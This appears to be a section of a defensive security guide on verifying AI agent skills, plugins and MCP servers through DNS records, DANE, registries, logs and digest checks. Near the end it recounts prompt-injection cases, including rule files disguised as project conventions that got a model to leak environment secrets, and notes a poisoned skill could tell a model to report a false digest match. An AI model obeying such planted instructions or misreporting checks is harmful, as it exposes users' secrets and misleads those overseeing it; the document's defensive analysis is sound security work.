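| TXT record | Control of the domain's DNS | com.example/… | Anyone with the private key or the DNS account |
| Website file | Control of the domain's website | com.example/… | The same people, and anyone who controls the web host |
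| GitHub | Control of an account, or the owner role in an organisation | io.github.name/… | Anyone who steals the login or a suitable token |

#### Common failures

Many login failures come from putting the DNS record in the wrong place. The registry accepts only a record at the apex (example.com), but publishers may put it under a special label, such as _mcp-auth.example.com, as email systems often do with keys. The documentation is inconsistent about whether this mistake produces a generic signature error or a specific message, so publishers shouldn't count on a helpful one.

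The documentation also contradicts itself about old records. In one place it warns that the registry will try a retired key first and reject the login, and in another it says the registry tries every valid key it finds. Publishers should delete retired records in either case. If the registry does try every key, anyone who has the old private key can still log in until the old record is deleted.

The website route fails more often for reasons that the publisher can't see. The registry fetches the file from Google's cloud, so the fetch can fail even if the file loads on the publisher's laptop. The site's firewall may block programs that aren't browsers, or block the region the request comes from. The domain may have a broken IPv6 address. The registry doesn't follow redirects, and some sites return an error page with a status code that means success.

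Each login attempt prints the expected record. The publisher should compare it with the published record before generating new keys, because new keys could introduce a second problem. The built-in OpenSSL command on a Mac can't generate Ed25519 keys, so the publisher needs a newer version of OpenSSL or a P-384 key.

The registry is still in preview and may undergo breaking changes or data resets. Anyone building on it should check these details against the current documentation on modelcontextprotocol.io.

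### From the registry entry to the package

The login controls who can write the entry com.example/invoices, but the entry points to a package that is usually hosted elsewhere. Without another check, an attacker could list someone else's popular package under their own name. The registry therefore requires most packages to name the server in return. For npm, the two files look like this, with other fields left out:

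```json
{"name": "com.example/invoices",
 "packages": [{"registryType": "npm",
               "identifier": "@example/invoices",
               "version": "1.0.0"}]}
```

```json
{"name": "@example/invoices",
 "version": "1.0.0",
 "mcpName": "com.example/invoices"}
```

The upper file is the registry's server.json and the lower one is the package's package.json. An attacker can't edit the package.json of someone else's package, so they can't add their entry's name to it. They could put com.example/invoices in their own package, but that does nothing unless they can also log in as com.example.

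Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* gives the rule for each kind of package:

| Package type | What the registry requires |
|---|---|
| npm | The server's name in the mcpName field of package.json |
| PyPI and NuGet | A line in the README with "mcp-name:" and the server's name |
| Container image | The server's name in a label called io.modelcontextprotocol.server.name |
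| MCPB bundle | A SHA-256 digest in the registry entry, and "mcp" somewhere in the download address |

The README line can be inside a comment, which is hidden on the formatted page. An attacker could propose a harmless-looking documentation change that adds a comment naming their own server. If the maintainer accepted it, the next release would appear to endorse the attacker's entry. Maintainers should review this line as carefully as code.

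The link shows that whoever releases the package agreed to the listing, but it doesn't fix the package's bytes. The documentation's sample entries for npm, PyPI and NuGet contain a version number and no digest, so the client depends on those registries to keep each version unchanged. A container image's tag is less reliable because its owner can move it to a different image, so publishers should use a digest instead.

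An MCPB bundle is a single file that contains an MCP server, and publishers host it as a GitHub or GitLab release. Its registry entry must include the file's digest, but the registry doesn't check that the digest is right. Clients are supposed to do that before installation. If a publisher enters the wrong digest, the registry will accept the entry, and the error may go unnoticed until a user's installation fails.

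The rules for bundles also don't require the bundle to name its server. An attacker could apparently list another publisher's genuine bundle under their own name, wait for people to install it, and then change the entry to point to a harmful file. The digest would match each time because the attacker writes the entry.

### DNS anchors with and without DNSSEC

The MCP Registry checks DNS for its users. In other designs, each client itself looks up the publisher's key in DNS, which gives the client two kinds of protection that are easy to confuse.

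One benefit of publishing a signing key in DNS is protection against a compromised web host. Suppose example.com offers a skill on its website and publishes the key that signs it in DNS. An attacker who takes over the website can replace the skill, but the replacement will fail verification because the attacker can't change the key in DNS. This holds whether or not the domain uses DNSSEC. If the key were in a file on the same website, the attacker could replace both. Nemethi calls a key in that position "self anchored" and considers it the usual arrangement for identity files on the web today.

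The separation between web hosting and DNS has to exist in practice too. Many small publishers buy both from one company under one login, and a thief with that password can change the skill and the key together.

AID's live proof stops an attacker who controls the web server only if the attacker can't use the private key that matches the one in DNS. Nemethi argues that the attacker would fail the proof because their keys won't match. But a server that signs a fresh value for every client needs access to the real key, so an attacker who controls the server can probably use it too. The key for signing skills can stay on a machine that isn't connected to the website, so DNS anchors protect released files better than they protect live servers.

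DNSSEC protects DNS records against changes in transit. Most domains are still unsigned, so many clients are protected only against a compromised web host.

Even when a domain is signed, most programs rely on a resolver to check the signatures. An attacker on the same café Wi-Fi could forge the resolver's reply, including the flag that marks an answer as checked. The client should check the signatures itself or use an encrypted connection to a resolver it trusts.

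### DANE: certificate digests in DNS

DANE is an older standard for publishing information about a server's HTTPS certificate in DNS. It uses a record type called TLSA, and the ANS draft by Courtney and colleagues specifies one for each agent:

```text
_443._tcp.support.example.com.  IN TLSA  3 0 1 <digest of the certificate>
```

The prefix stands for the normal HTTPS port. The 3 means the record describes the server's own certificate, not the issuing authority's, the 0 means the digest covers the whole certificate, and the 1 stands for SHA-256. When a client connects, it hashes the certificate it receives and compares the result with the record.

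DANE helps because clients normally accept a certificate from any of many authorities. An attacker who tricks one of them into issuing a certificate for support.example.com would still fail the DANE check. DANE doesn't stop an attacker who controls the web server, since the genuine certificate and its key are stored there. An attacker who controls the DNS account can get a new certificate and change the record to match. Like HTTPS, DANE authenticates the connection, not the text the agent reads.

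DANE depends on DNSSEC. If a company's domain is unsigned, ANS only warns the company, and clients fall back to the ordinary certificate check. The draft calls that check Bronze. Silver adds DANE, and Gold also adds the log. The level depends on what a client has checked, so two clients can reach different levels for the same agent.

Under the draft, clients use the fallback whenever a TLSA record isn't "secure", which would include a record with an invalid signature. An attacker on the network could then disable the DANE check by corrupting the DNS answer. Implementers should instead follow RFC 6698, the DANE standard, which requires clients to abandon the connection when the signature is invalid.

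A renewed certificate has a new digest even if the key stays the same, but the draft's list of operations includes no DNS change for a renewal. An operator who followed the list would break the DANE check at the first renewal. It is safer to publish the new record beside the old one before installing the new certificate.

DANE never became common on the web. Nemethi attributes this to the fact that it requires resolvers that validate DNSSEC and TLS software that checks DANE records, neither of which a website's owner could supply alone. AID and similar schemes need only a TXT record and an agent client that reads it, so they may spread more easily, though client makers still have to be persuaded to support each one.

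### Three drafts for agent records

Proposed DNS records for agents and MCP servers include those in ANS, *MCP DNS Discovery* (Morrison, 2026), and *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026).

| | ANS | MCP DNS Discovery | DNSid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main record | _ans.(agent's domain) | _mcp.(domain) | _dnsid.(agent's domain) |
| Contents | Version, protocol and address of the agent's metadata | Server address, transport, public key and a counter for key changes | Signed pointers to the agent's keys, status and log |
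| Other records | A pointer to the log entry; TLSA records for two certificates | One for the operator's legal identity, one for an individual's | None required |
| DNSSEC | Needed for DANE and for full verification | Required for the individual's record | Recommended |
| Status | Expired at the IETF on 15 October 2026; work continues at the Linux Foundation | Fifth revision, July 2026; expires 23 January 2027 | Individual draft, June 2026; expires 31 December 2026 |

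In ANS, a client looks for records that match its protocol and picks the one with the highest version. An attacker who can add a DNS record could add version 99.0.0 and attract every new client. The attack succeeds if the client doesn't check the log, where no such version exists.

Morrison's record contains the key itself, for example:

```text
_mcp.example.com.  IN TXT  "v=mcp1; url=https://mcp.example.com; proto=mcp;
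                            transport=streamable-http; pk=ed25519:<key>; epoch=3"
```

The client may confirm the key by finding it in the server's HTTPS certificate, using it to verify signed replies, or finding it in a description file that the server provides. The description file proves nothing, because an impostor can copy the public key from DNS into their own file. Clients should insist on the certificate or the signed replies, since both require the private key.

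The epoch number rises each time the key changes, so clients can reject most claims signed under an earlier key without a separate revocation list. The format allows only Ed25519, so it would need a new revision if that algorithm were broken. Morrison has withdrawn parts of the design. The previous revision described a log whose state went to four witnesses, but the witnesses don't exist. The current revision advises against publishing individuals' records in DNS, partly because they are hard to erase.

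Ihsanullah's DNSid record contains web addresses for the keys instead of the keys themselves, so publishers can change algorithms without having to fit a new key into a DNS record. The organisation responsible for the agent signs the record. However, an attacker who controls the web host could replace the agent's key file without invalidating that signature, so a client that relies on the agent's key must also check that key's history in a log.

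The size limit on TXT records may soon matter, because one string holds at most 255 bytes, far too few for an ML-DSA public key. A publisher could split the key across several strings, but many networks handle large DNS answers badly. It is simpler to put the key on a website and the key's SHA-256 digest in DNS. SLH-DSA public keys are short enough to fit in one string.

The draft describes accountability as strongest when each agent has a separately registered domain. This would also increase domain sales, and Ihsanullah works for Identity Digital, which runs domain registries. The draft does allow subdomains, which cost nothing extra.

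These records identify addresses and keys, but none includes a digest of the instructions or tool definitions that a model will read. A publisher can define a TXT record for a skill's digest, but clients won't look for it unless someone configures them to. It is better to publish a signing key, which can stay the same for many releases. A digest changes with each release, and resolvers cache DNS answers for minutes or hours, so some clients would compare the new skill with the previous version's digest.

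### Verified names that mislead

A registry can verify that a name belongs to the account using it, but not that it is the name the user had in mind. Courtney and colleagues describe a payment agent that is told to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has set up a similar domain and obtained a valid certificate for it. The usual certificate proves only control of a domain, so the payment agent can't tell the attacker's domain from the supplier's. Some certificates name a legal organisation, but operators rarely use them for agents.

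The same trick should work in the MCP Registry. Someone could open a GitHub account called example-official and publish io.github.example-official/invoices with the title "Example Invoices", and it would pass each documented check. Clients should therefore show the full name as well as the title, and users should copy the name from the publisher's documentation instead of picking it from search results. An agent that can install skills by itself needs a list of allowed names, since it may choose by description alone.

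Two recent attacks show how much a check of names can do.

The backdoored Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace had the genuine identifier, Anthropic.claude-code, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that the attacker put altered copies directly on the cache from which the marketplace serves extensions. The attacker had not registered a similar name or broken into Anthropic's account. The attacker first obtained recordings of coding-agent sessions with a stolen access key that Cursor had issued to the AI company Fireworks. A few of the recordings contained credentials, which the attacker used to get further into Cursor's systems.

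At most 5,000 users received the altered extension. Checking its name would not have protected them, because the name was correct. Open VSX, the registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, never had the malicious copy. Microsoft said its own marketplace and the npm package were unaffected (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). A client that had the genuine digest from any source other than Cursor's cache could have rejected the altered copy.

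The TrojanPony campaign relied on names. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes an AIR Security investigation that found an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills since July, such as ponytail-improved, a copy of ponytail. The copies installed a program that steals passwords and other credentials. On 26 November, AIR counted 487 public repositories with the malicious files, including 413 forks (copies of a repository under other accounts).

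In this case, a namespace would have helped users who knew the original author's account name, since ponytail-improved came from a different account. Other users would have seen a verified name and had no reason to doubt it. A namespace also wouldn't have helped with 20 of the repositories, which belonged to a real developer whose access token the attacker had stolen.

Other signs of quality were misleading too. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* also reports that one copy was still on the marketplace skills.sh after passing three security scans. The copies included a genuine, validly signed updater from the text editor Notepad++, which loaded the attacker's library from the same folder when it started. The updater's signature didn't cover the other files in the folder, but a folder digest signed by ponytail's real author would have exposed the added files.

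Attackers can also clone a skill and add malicious code later, according to Zenity Labs research described in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of such skills had 1.7 million downloads. The later version keeps the name that users already accepted, so they need a digest of the approved version to notice the change.

### Expired and transferred domains

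Someone who bought example.com after its registration lapsed could add a new key to its DNS, log in to the MCP Registry and release a new version of com.example/invoices. Existing users would see an update under the same name. GitHub names have a similar risk, because an io.github name contains the account's username rather than its permanent numeric ID.

DNS alone can't reveal that the domain was sold. According to Nemethi, AID's designers accept this limitation in exchange for simple key changes, and treat whoever holds the domain as the agent's owner. A client that stores the old key, as SchemaPin's clients do, would at least prompt its user about the new one.

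ANS has three ways to notice a new owner, each with a gap:

- The registration authority checks control of the domain again at every renewal and new version. The buyer would pass this check, so it mainly reveals that the previous owner has lost the domain.
- The integrity monitor checks public registration data, but it may miss a sale if both owners use the same privacy service, which puts its own details in place of theirs.
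- The authority looks for a new operator that registers a version while another operator's registration is active. It must then revoke the older registration. This suits a genuine sale, but a thief who hijacked the domain for an afternoon might be able to get the real company's agent revoked.

If the domain simply expires and stays unused, repeated checks fail and the authority revokes its agents.

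DNSid is designed to let auditors check an agent's old work after its domain has changed hands. Suppose an agent signed a financial report in March and its domain was sold in June. An auditor who looks up the domain in September finds the new owner's keys. The DNSid log keeps signed records of when each key was in use and which organisation was responsible for the agent, so the auditor can still check the March signature. This works only if the log also preserves the old keys, because a digest of a key isn't enough to verify a signature.

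Publishers can prevent most accidental losses by turning on automatic renewal, locking the domain against transfers and protecting the registrar account with a second login factor. The registrar account needs the most protection because anyone who controls it can point the whole domain to other DNS servers. Companies that retire a product should keep paying for its domain for as long as old clients might connect to it.

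## Combine the channels and decide what disagreement means

Each channel described so far can fail. A thief with the website's password can replace a key published there, and a thief with the DNS password can replace a TXT record. If the author of the PDF-form skill published the key in both places and clients refused the skill unless the two copies matched, neither thief could succeed alone. More generally, if every channel must agree and the channels fail independently, an attacker has to take over all of them.

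The argument holds only if clients actually compare the channels and no single event compromises several of them at once. Existing designs often fail to meet one of these conditions.

### How one theft can open every channel

Suppose the author uses three channels, and attackers have a 2% chance per year of taking over each one. (These numbers are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.) If the three break-ins are independent, the chance that all three happen in the same year is

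0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

or 1 in 125,000. Now suppose the author's laptop holds the passwords for all three, and there is a 0.5% chance per year that someone steals it and gets in. The total becomes

1 − (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.000008) ≈ 0.005

which is about 600 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the laptop. A fourth channel with its password on the same laptop would change almost nothing. It would help much more to give one of the three channels to a colleague, who keeps its login on a hardware key. A thief would then need the laptop and a separate break-in, with a probability of 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001, so the total would fall to about 0.01%. Even with everything on one laptop, three channels are better than one, for which the same assumptions give about 2.5%.

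Attackers do steal credentials in bulk. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes a self-spreading program that compromised more than 500 npm packages. The program searched each infected environment for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. NCSC NZ's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), from New Zealand's agency, adds that the program logged in to npm as the developer. Those three cloud companies all host websites and DNS, so for some publishers one infection could have given the attacker access to the repository, the registry account, the website and the DNS records.

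A recovery email address can do the same damage as the laptop, and so can a repository that automatically feeds both the website and the package registry. A shared signature algorithm can also make the channels fail together. If three channels carry the same P-256 key and someone learns to compute private keys for that curve, all three will confirm a key that the attacker can use.

Designers sometimes call channels independent when they aren't. Madatha describes the registry checksum, the lockfile and the audit log in the system for managing agent definitions as "three independent integrity stores". But one program running under the developer's account can forge the lockfile's default stamp and rewrite the log. That leaves the registry checksum, which the system compares only at installation.

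Nemethi proposes that a channel that publishes a server's key must be independent of the server and no easier to compromise. A public pastebin meets the first requirement but not the second. The second requirement matters most when a client relies on a single channel. If every channel must agree, a pastebin can't weaken the others, but it adds little security and its outages will block legitimate releases.

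To find shared causes, the author can list every login and key that can change each channel, where each one is stored, and who can reset it. The author then counts how many channels a thief could change with each item.

### Anchor the key or every release

A channel can carry the publisher's key or the digest of each release. If it carries the key, the publisher writes to each channel once and then signs releases. Someone who steals the signing key can sign a malicious release without changing any channel. Clients will find the same genuine key on every channel and the release will verify against it, so adding channels doesn't protect against a stolen key.

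With anchored digests, the thief must also write the malicious release's digest to every channel, but the author must do the same for every honest release. Publishing one release a month to three channels takes 36 writes a year, which a person can do by hand. A team that releases 20 times a day would need 60 writes a day, so it will automate them. The easiest way is to give one build job the credentials for all three channels, and an attacker who takes over that job gets everything the laptop thief got.

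Publishers may automate updates even for keys, which rarely change. JACS's *DNS Trust Anchoring* describes a system for tying agents' keys to domain names, in which publishers must update their DNS records by hand or have a build system do it.

A reasonable compromise is to put the key in DNS and on the website, and to publish digests in one more channel that the build job can't write to. A second maintainer reviews the release, computes its digest on another machine and posts the digest to that channel. If the project has many skills, the maintainer can post one digest of a manifest that lists them all. This manual process won't work for a team with 20 releases a day, which would do better to log its digests automatically and watch the log.

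### One key in three places

Datamancy, an MCP server that supplies prompts to agents, is a working example of a key anchored in several places. Its npm package contains the author's public key. When an agent asks for a prompt, the package downloads a manifest from the project's website, verifies the manifest's signature with that key, and compares the prompt's SHA-256 digest with the one in the manifest. An attacker who replaces everything on the website can't produce the signature, so the package rejects the new prompts.

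The user still has to find out whether the key in the package is the author's. datamancy prints the key's fingerprint for users to compare with the source code on GitHub, a page on the author's site, and a DNS TXT record. Algebraic Intelligence's *We Are (Hive Mind)*, the author's account of the project, calls the package source, the author's domain and the TXT record "three independent places".

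The author's page and the TXT record are not fully independent, because both belong to the domain datamancer.dev. Anyone who controls its DNS account can edit the record and point the page at another server. The software checks only the packaged key, so a user who skips the manual comparison relies on npm alone.

The manual step has a gap too, because the suggested command reads the key from a file in the installed package. A malicious release could leave the genuine key in that file and use another one in its code, and the fingerprints would still match. To rule this out, a user would have to review the package's code and then save a digest of the reviewed package. The suggested configuration also leaves the package version unpinned, so users should add an exact version number.

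By default, datamancy follows the newest manifest with a valid signature, so someone who stole the signing key could send new prompts to every user who keeps that setting. Users can instead set a digest, which makes datamancy accept only the one version of the whole collection that matches it. The thief couldn't send new prompts to these users, but they also miss every correction until they change the digest.

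### What false alarms cost

Suppose each of three channels gives the client the right answer 99.9% of the time and fails otherwise because of outages, expired certificates, stale caches or typing errors. If these failures are independent, all three channels are right with probability 0.999³ ≈ 0.997, so about 0.3% of checks fail without any attack. A company that makes 10,000 checks a day would see about 30 such failures a day, and its staff would soon learn to click past them. The rate would be somewhat lower if one outage often took down several channels together.

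A client could accept two channels out of three. False alarms would drop to about 3 × 0.001² = 0.000003 of checks, or one a month for the same company. The effect on security depends on who holds the credentials:

| Who holds the credentials | Yearly risk if all three must agree | Yearly risk if two are enough |
|---|---|---|
| One laptop holds all three | 0.50% | 0.62% |
| One laptop holds two, a colleague holds the third | 0.01% | 0.62% |

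In the first row, the looser rule adds little risk, because the laptop thief gets in under either rule. In the second row, it removes the benefit of involving the colleague, because the laptop alone now gives the thief access to enough channels.

Clients can avoid most of this trade-off by handling missing answers differently from conflicting ones. During an outage, a channel usually returns no answer, whereas a replaced key produces a conflicting one. A client can retry when an answer is missing and refuse to proceed when answers conflict. But attackers can also block answers, so the retry rule needs as much care as the refusal rule.

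### When a channel gives no answer

#### SchemaPin and AgentPin

Since May 2026, ThirdKeyAI has let SchemaPin publishers put the fingerprint of their website key in DNS, as an optional second check. AgentPin, a related protocol for agents, uses the same rule, as jaschadub explains in *v0.3.0-alpha.1 (P1.2)* (2026):

- If there is no DNS record, the client continues with the website's key.
- If the record matches, the client continues.
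- If the record is malformed or doesn't match, the client refuses.

jaschadub's reason for refusing is that a publisher who posts the record has made DNS part of the evidence, and a client can't tell which of two conflicting channels is genuine. The check stops an attacker who controls only the web host, and one who has tricked a certificate authority into issuing a certificate for the domain. It doesn't stop someone who controls both channels or who can tamper with the client's DNS answers.

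The first line of the rule lets publishers adopt the check when they like, but it also lets an attacker who has replaced the website's key bypass the check by making the DNS record disappear. Someone who has stolen the DNS password can delete the record, and an attacker on the client's network may be able to forge a response indicating that no record exists.

Blocking the lookup might be enough to get past a careless client. SchemaPin's Go library returns an empty result when there is no record and reports failed lookups as errors. ThirdKeyAI's short example passes the result on without checking the error. A developer who copied the example and discarded the error would probably treat a blocked lookup as a missing record.

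AgentPin has another weakness. Its website file can list several keys, so that publishers can change keys gradually, and the DNS record needs to match only one of them. An attacker who controls the website could add their own key and leave the genuine one in place. As jaschadub describes it, the check would still pass, because it compares the DNS record with the file and not with the key that made the signature. Clients should require the DNS record to match the key that signed the content. Publishers would then sign with both the old and new keys during a change.

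Publishers also can't assume that clients run the check. Older versions of both protocols ignore the record, and the lookup was off by default in AgentPin's Rust library.

#### Bronze, Silver and Gold

The Agent Name Service names its three levels after what the client has verified. Courtney and colleagues assign each check to a different channel:

| Tier | What the client checks | Channel it adds |
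|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server's web certificate | Certificate authorities |
| Silver | Also the certificate's digest in a TLSA record | DNS with DNSSEC |
| Gold | Also the agent's entry in the transparency log | The log's signing key |

The draft expects clients to choose a tier according to the risk of the transaction. But if the log is unreachable, the client falls back to the first two checks and records the downgrade, and that record helps only if someone reads it. The client also skips DANE when the TLSA record isn't usable, so an attacker with a fraudulent certificate and a position on the client's network could disable both extra checks, leaving only the one that the certificate passes.

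The three channels also depend on each other. Someone who takes over the domain's DNS account can get a new certificate, TLSA record and registration, and so pass all three Gold checks. The attacker must still leave a public entry in the log, which the lower tiers don't require.

The draft is more careful about a compromised registration authority. It requires that the authority's access to a customer's DNS exclude TLSA records, so an attacker who controls the authority can't also forge the DANE check.

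Software may follow different rules from the draft. By default, the verification library ans-verify rejects an agent after any error. Developers can choose a milder setting that accepts a saved log entry up to a maximum age, so an agent revoked since the entry was saved would still pass. The DANE check, which protects against a compromised authority, is off unless the developer turns it on.

The library also finds the log through a DNS record on the agent's domain. It accepts any address in that record unless the developer lists the log servers to trust. Without that list, a thief with the DNS password could direct clients to a false log and avoid leaving an entry in the real one, so developers should always set it.

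A payment agent should wait for Gold before it sends $50,000, even if the log is down for an hour. An agent that only reads a public price list could continue at Silver.

#### What an attacker gains by blocking a channel

| System | What the attacker blocks or removes | What the client then relies on |
|---|---|---|
| SchemaPin and AgentPin | The DNS record | The key on the website, or a saved key |
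| ANS draft | The log | The certificate and DANE |
| ANS draft | A usable TLSA record | The certificate |
| AID with "balanced" settings | The DNS record | A file on the website |
| JACS with DNS optional | The DNS record | A fingerprint in the signed document |
| datamancy | The website | The last copy it verified since starting |

The JACS fallback is the weakest in the table, because an attacker who writes the document also writes the fingerprint. JACS lists this downgrade among its known attacks and advises organisations that deal with each other to require DNS. datamancy's fallback is the least useful to an attacker, because the client can only repeat content it has verified.

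### Remember which channels had an anchor

A client that once saw a DNS record can treat the record's disappearance as a warning. In *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026), if a key the client saw before has changed or vanished, the "balanced" preset warns the user and the "strict" preset refuses. The strict preset also turns off the website fallback and requires DNSSEC.

Strict clients will sometimes refuse honest publishers. AID allows only one key in DNS at a time and leaves managed key changes to a possible later extension. When a publisher replaces its key, every strict client that stored the old key will fail until someone approves the new one on that client.

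Email has a similar mechanism called MTA-STS, in which a domain publishes a policy requiring encrypted, authenticated delivery, and senders save it. APNIC's *SMTP downgrade attacks and MTA-STS* (2024) reports tests in which Gmail could send its first message to a domain before fetching the policy, so an attacker could still downgrade that message. The standard allows this so that mail isn't delayed. Installing skills is less urgent, so a client should finish its lookups before it loads anything.

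Memory doesn't help a new client, and some clients are always new. A build server may start from an empty disk every time, and datamancy forgets the newest version it has seen whenever it restarts. An attacker who controls the website can then offer it an old manifest, which still has a valid signature. Teams can solve this by storing the expected channels in the project's reviewed lockfile, for example:

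```yaml
pdf-form:
  key: sha256:<fingerprint>
  must_match: [website, dns]
  minimum_version: 1.2.0
```

A build server that reads this file knows on its first run that a missing DNS record is a problem.

The expectation must not come from the content being checked. By default, JACS requires DNS only if the agent's document includes a domain, so an attacker who replaced the document could apparently turn off the check by leaving the domain out. Setting the requirement in the client's configuration prevents this.

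A domain signed with DNSSEC can prove that a record doesn't exist, so a client that checks the signatures can distinguish a deleted record from a blocked or forged answer. The client still can't tell whether the owner or a thief deleted the record.

### When the channels disagree

Most conflicts will probably come from mistakes, and key changes are a likely source. If a SchemaPin publisher replaces the key on the website and the fingerprint in DNS at the same time, and resolvers may cache the old record for an hour, as in AgentPin's example, some clients will reject the publisher's tools for up to an hour. It is better to shorten the cache time to a few minutes the day before the change and accept a brief interruption. Deleting the DNS record first would avoid the conflict, but clients that have stored the record would treat its absence as an attack.

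A client can't tell such a mistake from an attack by comparing the two answers. It shouldn't take a majority vote, because the website and the DNS record may share a login, and an attacker who has it could use both to outvote the registry. Two matching channels out of three should be enough only if the third gives no answer, and only for low-risk content, since an attacker may have blocked the third.

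A team can handle a conflict like this:

1. Keep using the last approved copy and don't install the new one.
2. Save the conflicting answers, the time and the name of the resolver.
3. Look again from another network, after the record's cache time has passed.
4. If the conflict remains, ask the publisher, using contact details saved before it began.
5. Accept a new key only after a person has found the cause.

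The first step keeps a false alarm from stopping work. When a signature fails, datamancy does the same automatically by continuing to serve the last verified prompts, and it writes a prominent log message. But an attacker who can't forge a release may still want to keep users on an old one with a known flaw, so the old copy should have a time limit, after which the client stops and asks for help.

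### Which attackers each channel stops

In the table below, an attacker wants a new user to accept a malicious version of the PDF-form skill. In each column, the client relies on that channel alone. In the first two columns, the client uses the key it finds to verify the skill's signature. In the third, a package registry lists the digest of each release. In the fourth, the client accepts only logged releases and the publisher watches the log. Except in the look-alike row, the client starts with the right domain and package name.

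If a client requires all four channels, one "prevented" in an attack's row is enough to stop that attack. A digest helps against a stolen signing key, but a second copy of the key doesn't. The registry digest fails against a compromised build system only because the build job uploads it. If a maintainer compared the release with the reviewed source and then posted the digest, the digest would stop that attack too.

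| Attacker's position | Key on the website | Key in DNS | Digest in a registry | Watched log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network path | Prevented by HTTPS | Prevented if the client checks DNSSEC; otherwise not addressed | Prevented by HTTPS | Detected later |
| Web host | Not addressed | Prevented | Prevented | Detected later |
| Registry account | Prevented | Prevented | Not addressed | Detected later |
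| DNS account | Not addressed | Not addressed | Prevented, unless the domain unlocks the registry account | Detected later |
| Build system | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Detected later, if someone outside the build approves releases |
| Signing key | Not addressed | Not addressed | Prevented | Detected later |
| Log operator | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Detected later, if there are independent witnesses |
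| Laptop with every credential | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Detected later, if the alarms reach someone else |
| Look-alike publisher | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Detected later, if the monitor searches for similar names |
| Real publisher | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

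## Verify at installation and before each load

Pins, signatures and anchors protect nobody until a client compares them with the files it is about to use. Suppose a team has reviewed version 1.2.0 of the PDF-form skill, and its lockfile records the folder digest, the author's key and the channels that must confirm the key. When a developer installs the skill, the client should do the following, in this order:

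1. Fetch the files into a holding folder that it doesn't load skills from. Turn off any scripts that a package manager would run during installation, because they would run before the checks.
2. Compute the digest of the files that arrived and compare it with the lockfile.
3. Verify the signature, and check that the signer is the one the lockfile names.
4. Check the log's inclusion proof and look up the key on the other channels.
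5. Check that the version is not older than the newest one it has already accepted.
6. Apply the team's policy, such as which sources it allows and who must approve a skill that runs shell commands.
7. Store the digest, version, signer and approval where the agent can't edit them, and move the files into place.
8. Whenever it is about to load one of the files, compute the digest again and compare.

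If a check fails, the client keeps using the last approved copy. A new release has no digest in the lockfile yet, so the client must check the computed digest against the signature and the anchors, and a reviewer must approve it before the client stores it.

The comparison before each load is useful even for files that passed earlier checks, because they may have changed since. Coding agents can often edit the folders their skills are in, so one malicious skill could rewrite another during a session. A check at startup would miss this, because the client loads the body of a skill only when a task needs it, perhaps hours later. Hashing a megabyte takes a few milliseconds on an ordinary laptop, so checking before each load adds little delay.

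The client must also load the same bytes that it checked. If it hashes a file and then opens it a second time, an attacker can swap the file in between. Anthropic's *Changelog* records a flaw of this type in Claude Code's file tools, which would follow a symbolic link that someone had swapped after the permission check. Reading the file once avoids the problem:

```python
def load(path, approved):
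    data = read_bytes(path)
    if sha256(data) != approved[path]:
        raise Refused(path)
    return data   # the model gets these bytes, not a second read
```

Scripts are harder to verify before each load because another program opens them later. The client can keep the approved copies in a folder that the agent's account can read but not write.

In Codex 0.172.0, released on 24 November, an optional local MCP server with a saved tool list starts only when the model first calls one of its tools, according to oaoage's *Codex CLI 0.172.0* (2026). The model chooses the tool from the saved list, but the server's package may have changed since the client saved the list. A client that works this way should request the current definitions as soon as the server starts and compare them with the saved ones before sending the call.

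### Use ordinary code for the checks

A model can't do this check, because it would have to read the content to check it, and reading it may be enough to start the attack. Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace, passed rule files from the project folder to the model. Red Hat recounts a test of the plugin in which researchers at Pluto Security disguised five malicious payloads as ordinary project conventions. All five got Claude Opus 4.6 to leak environment variables and local secrets, and the model flagged none of them. Newer models may resist more of these files, but instructions in a file can't manipulate a digest comparison.

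A model can't reliably compute SHA-256 by itself. It would have to run a command and report the result, and a poisoned skill could include an instruction to report a match. An instruction in SKILL.md to verify the skill's digest is useless, because anyone who can alter the skill can also alter that instruction.

The checks have to finish before any part of a plugin runs. Plugins can include session-start hooks, which Claude Code runs before the user types anything. If a team runs its own check as another hook, a malicious hook may run first or at the same time. It is safer to write a small program that checks the files and then starts the client.

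### Plugin4Shell: four agents that skipped the comparison

A marketplace can pin a plugin to a Git commit. Git computes the commit's 40-character identifier from its content. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never confirmed that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different files while the pin still appeared valid. An agent that updates plugins automatically could install the different files without any action by the user.

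Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, calls the missing check a one-line fix. After fetching the plugin, the client confirms that the pinned commit is on disk and stops if it isn't. Comparing a folder digest with a lockfile would also have caught the swap, and the client's developers wouldn't have needed to know how the swap worked in Git.

AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

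| Product | Fixed version | What the vendor's pages show |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes don't mention the fix; AIR says Anthropic confirmed it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a change that verifies the commits of Git plugins |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google moved consumer users to another program in June |

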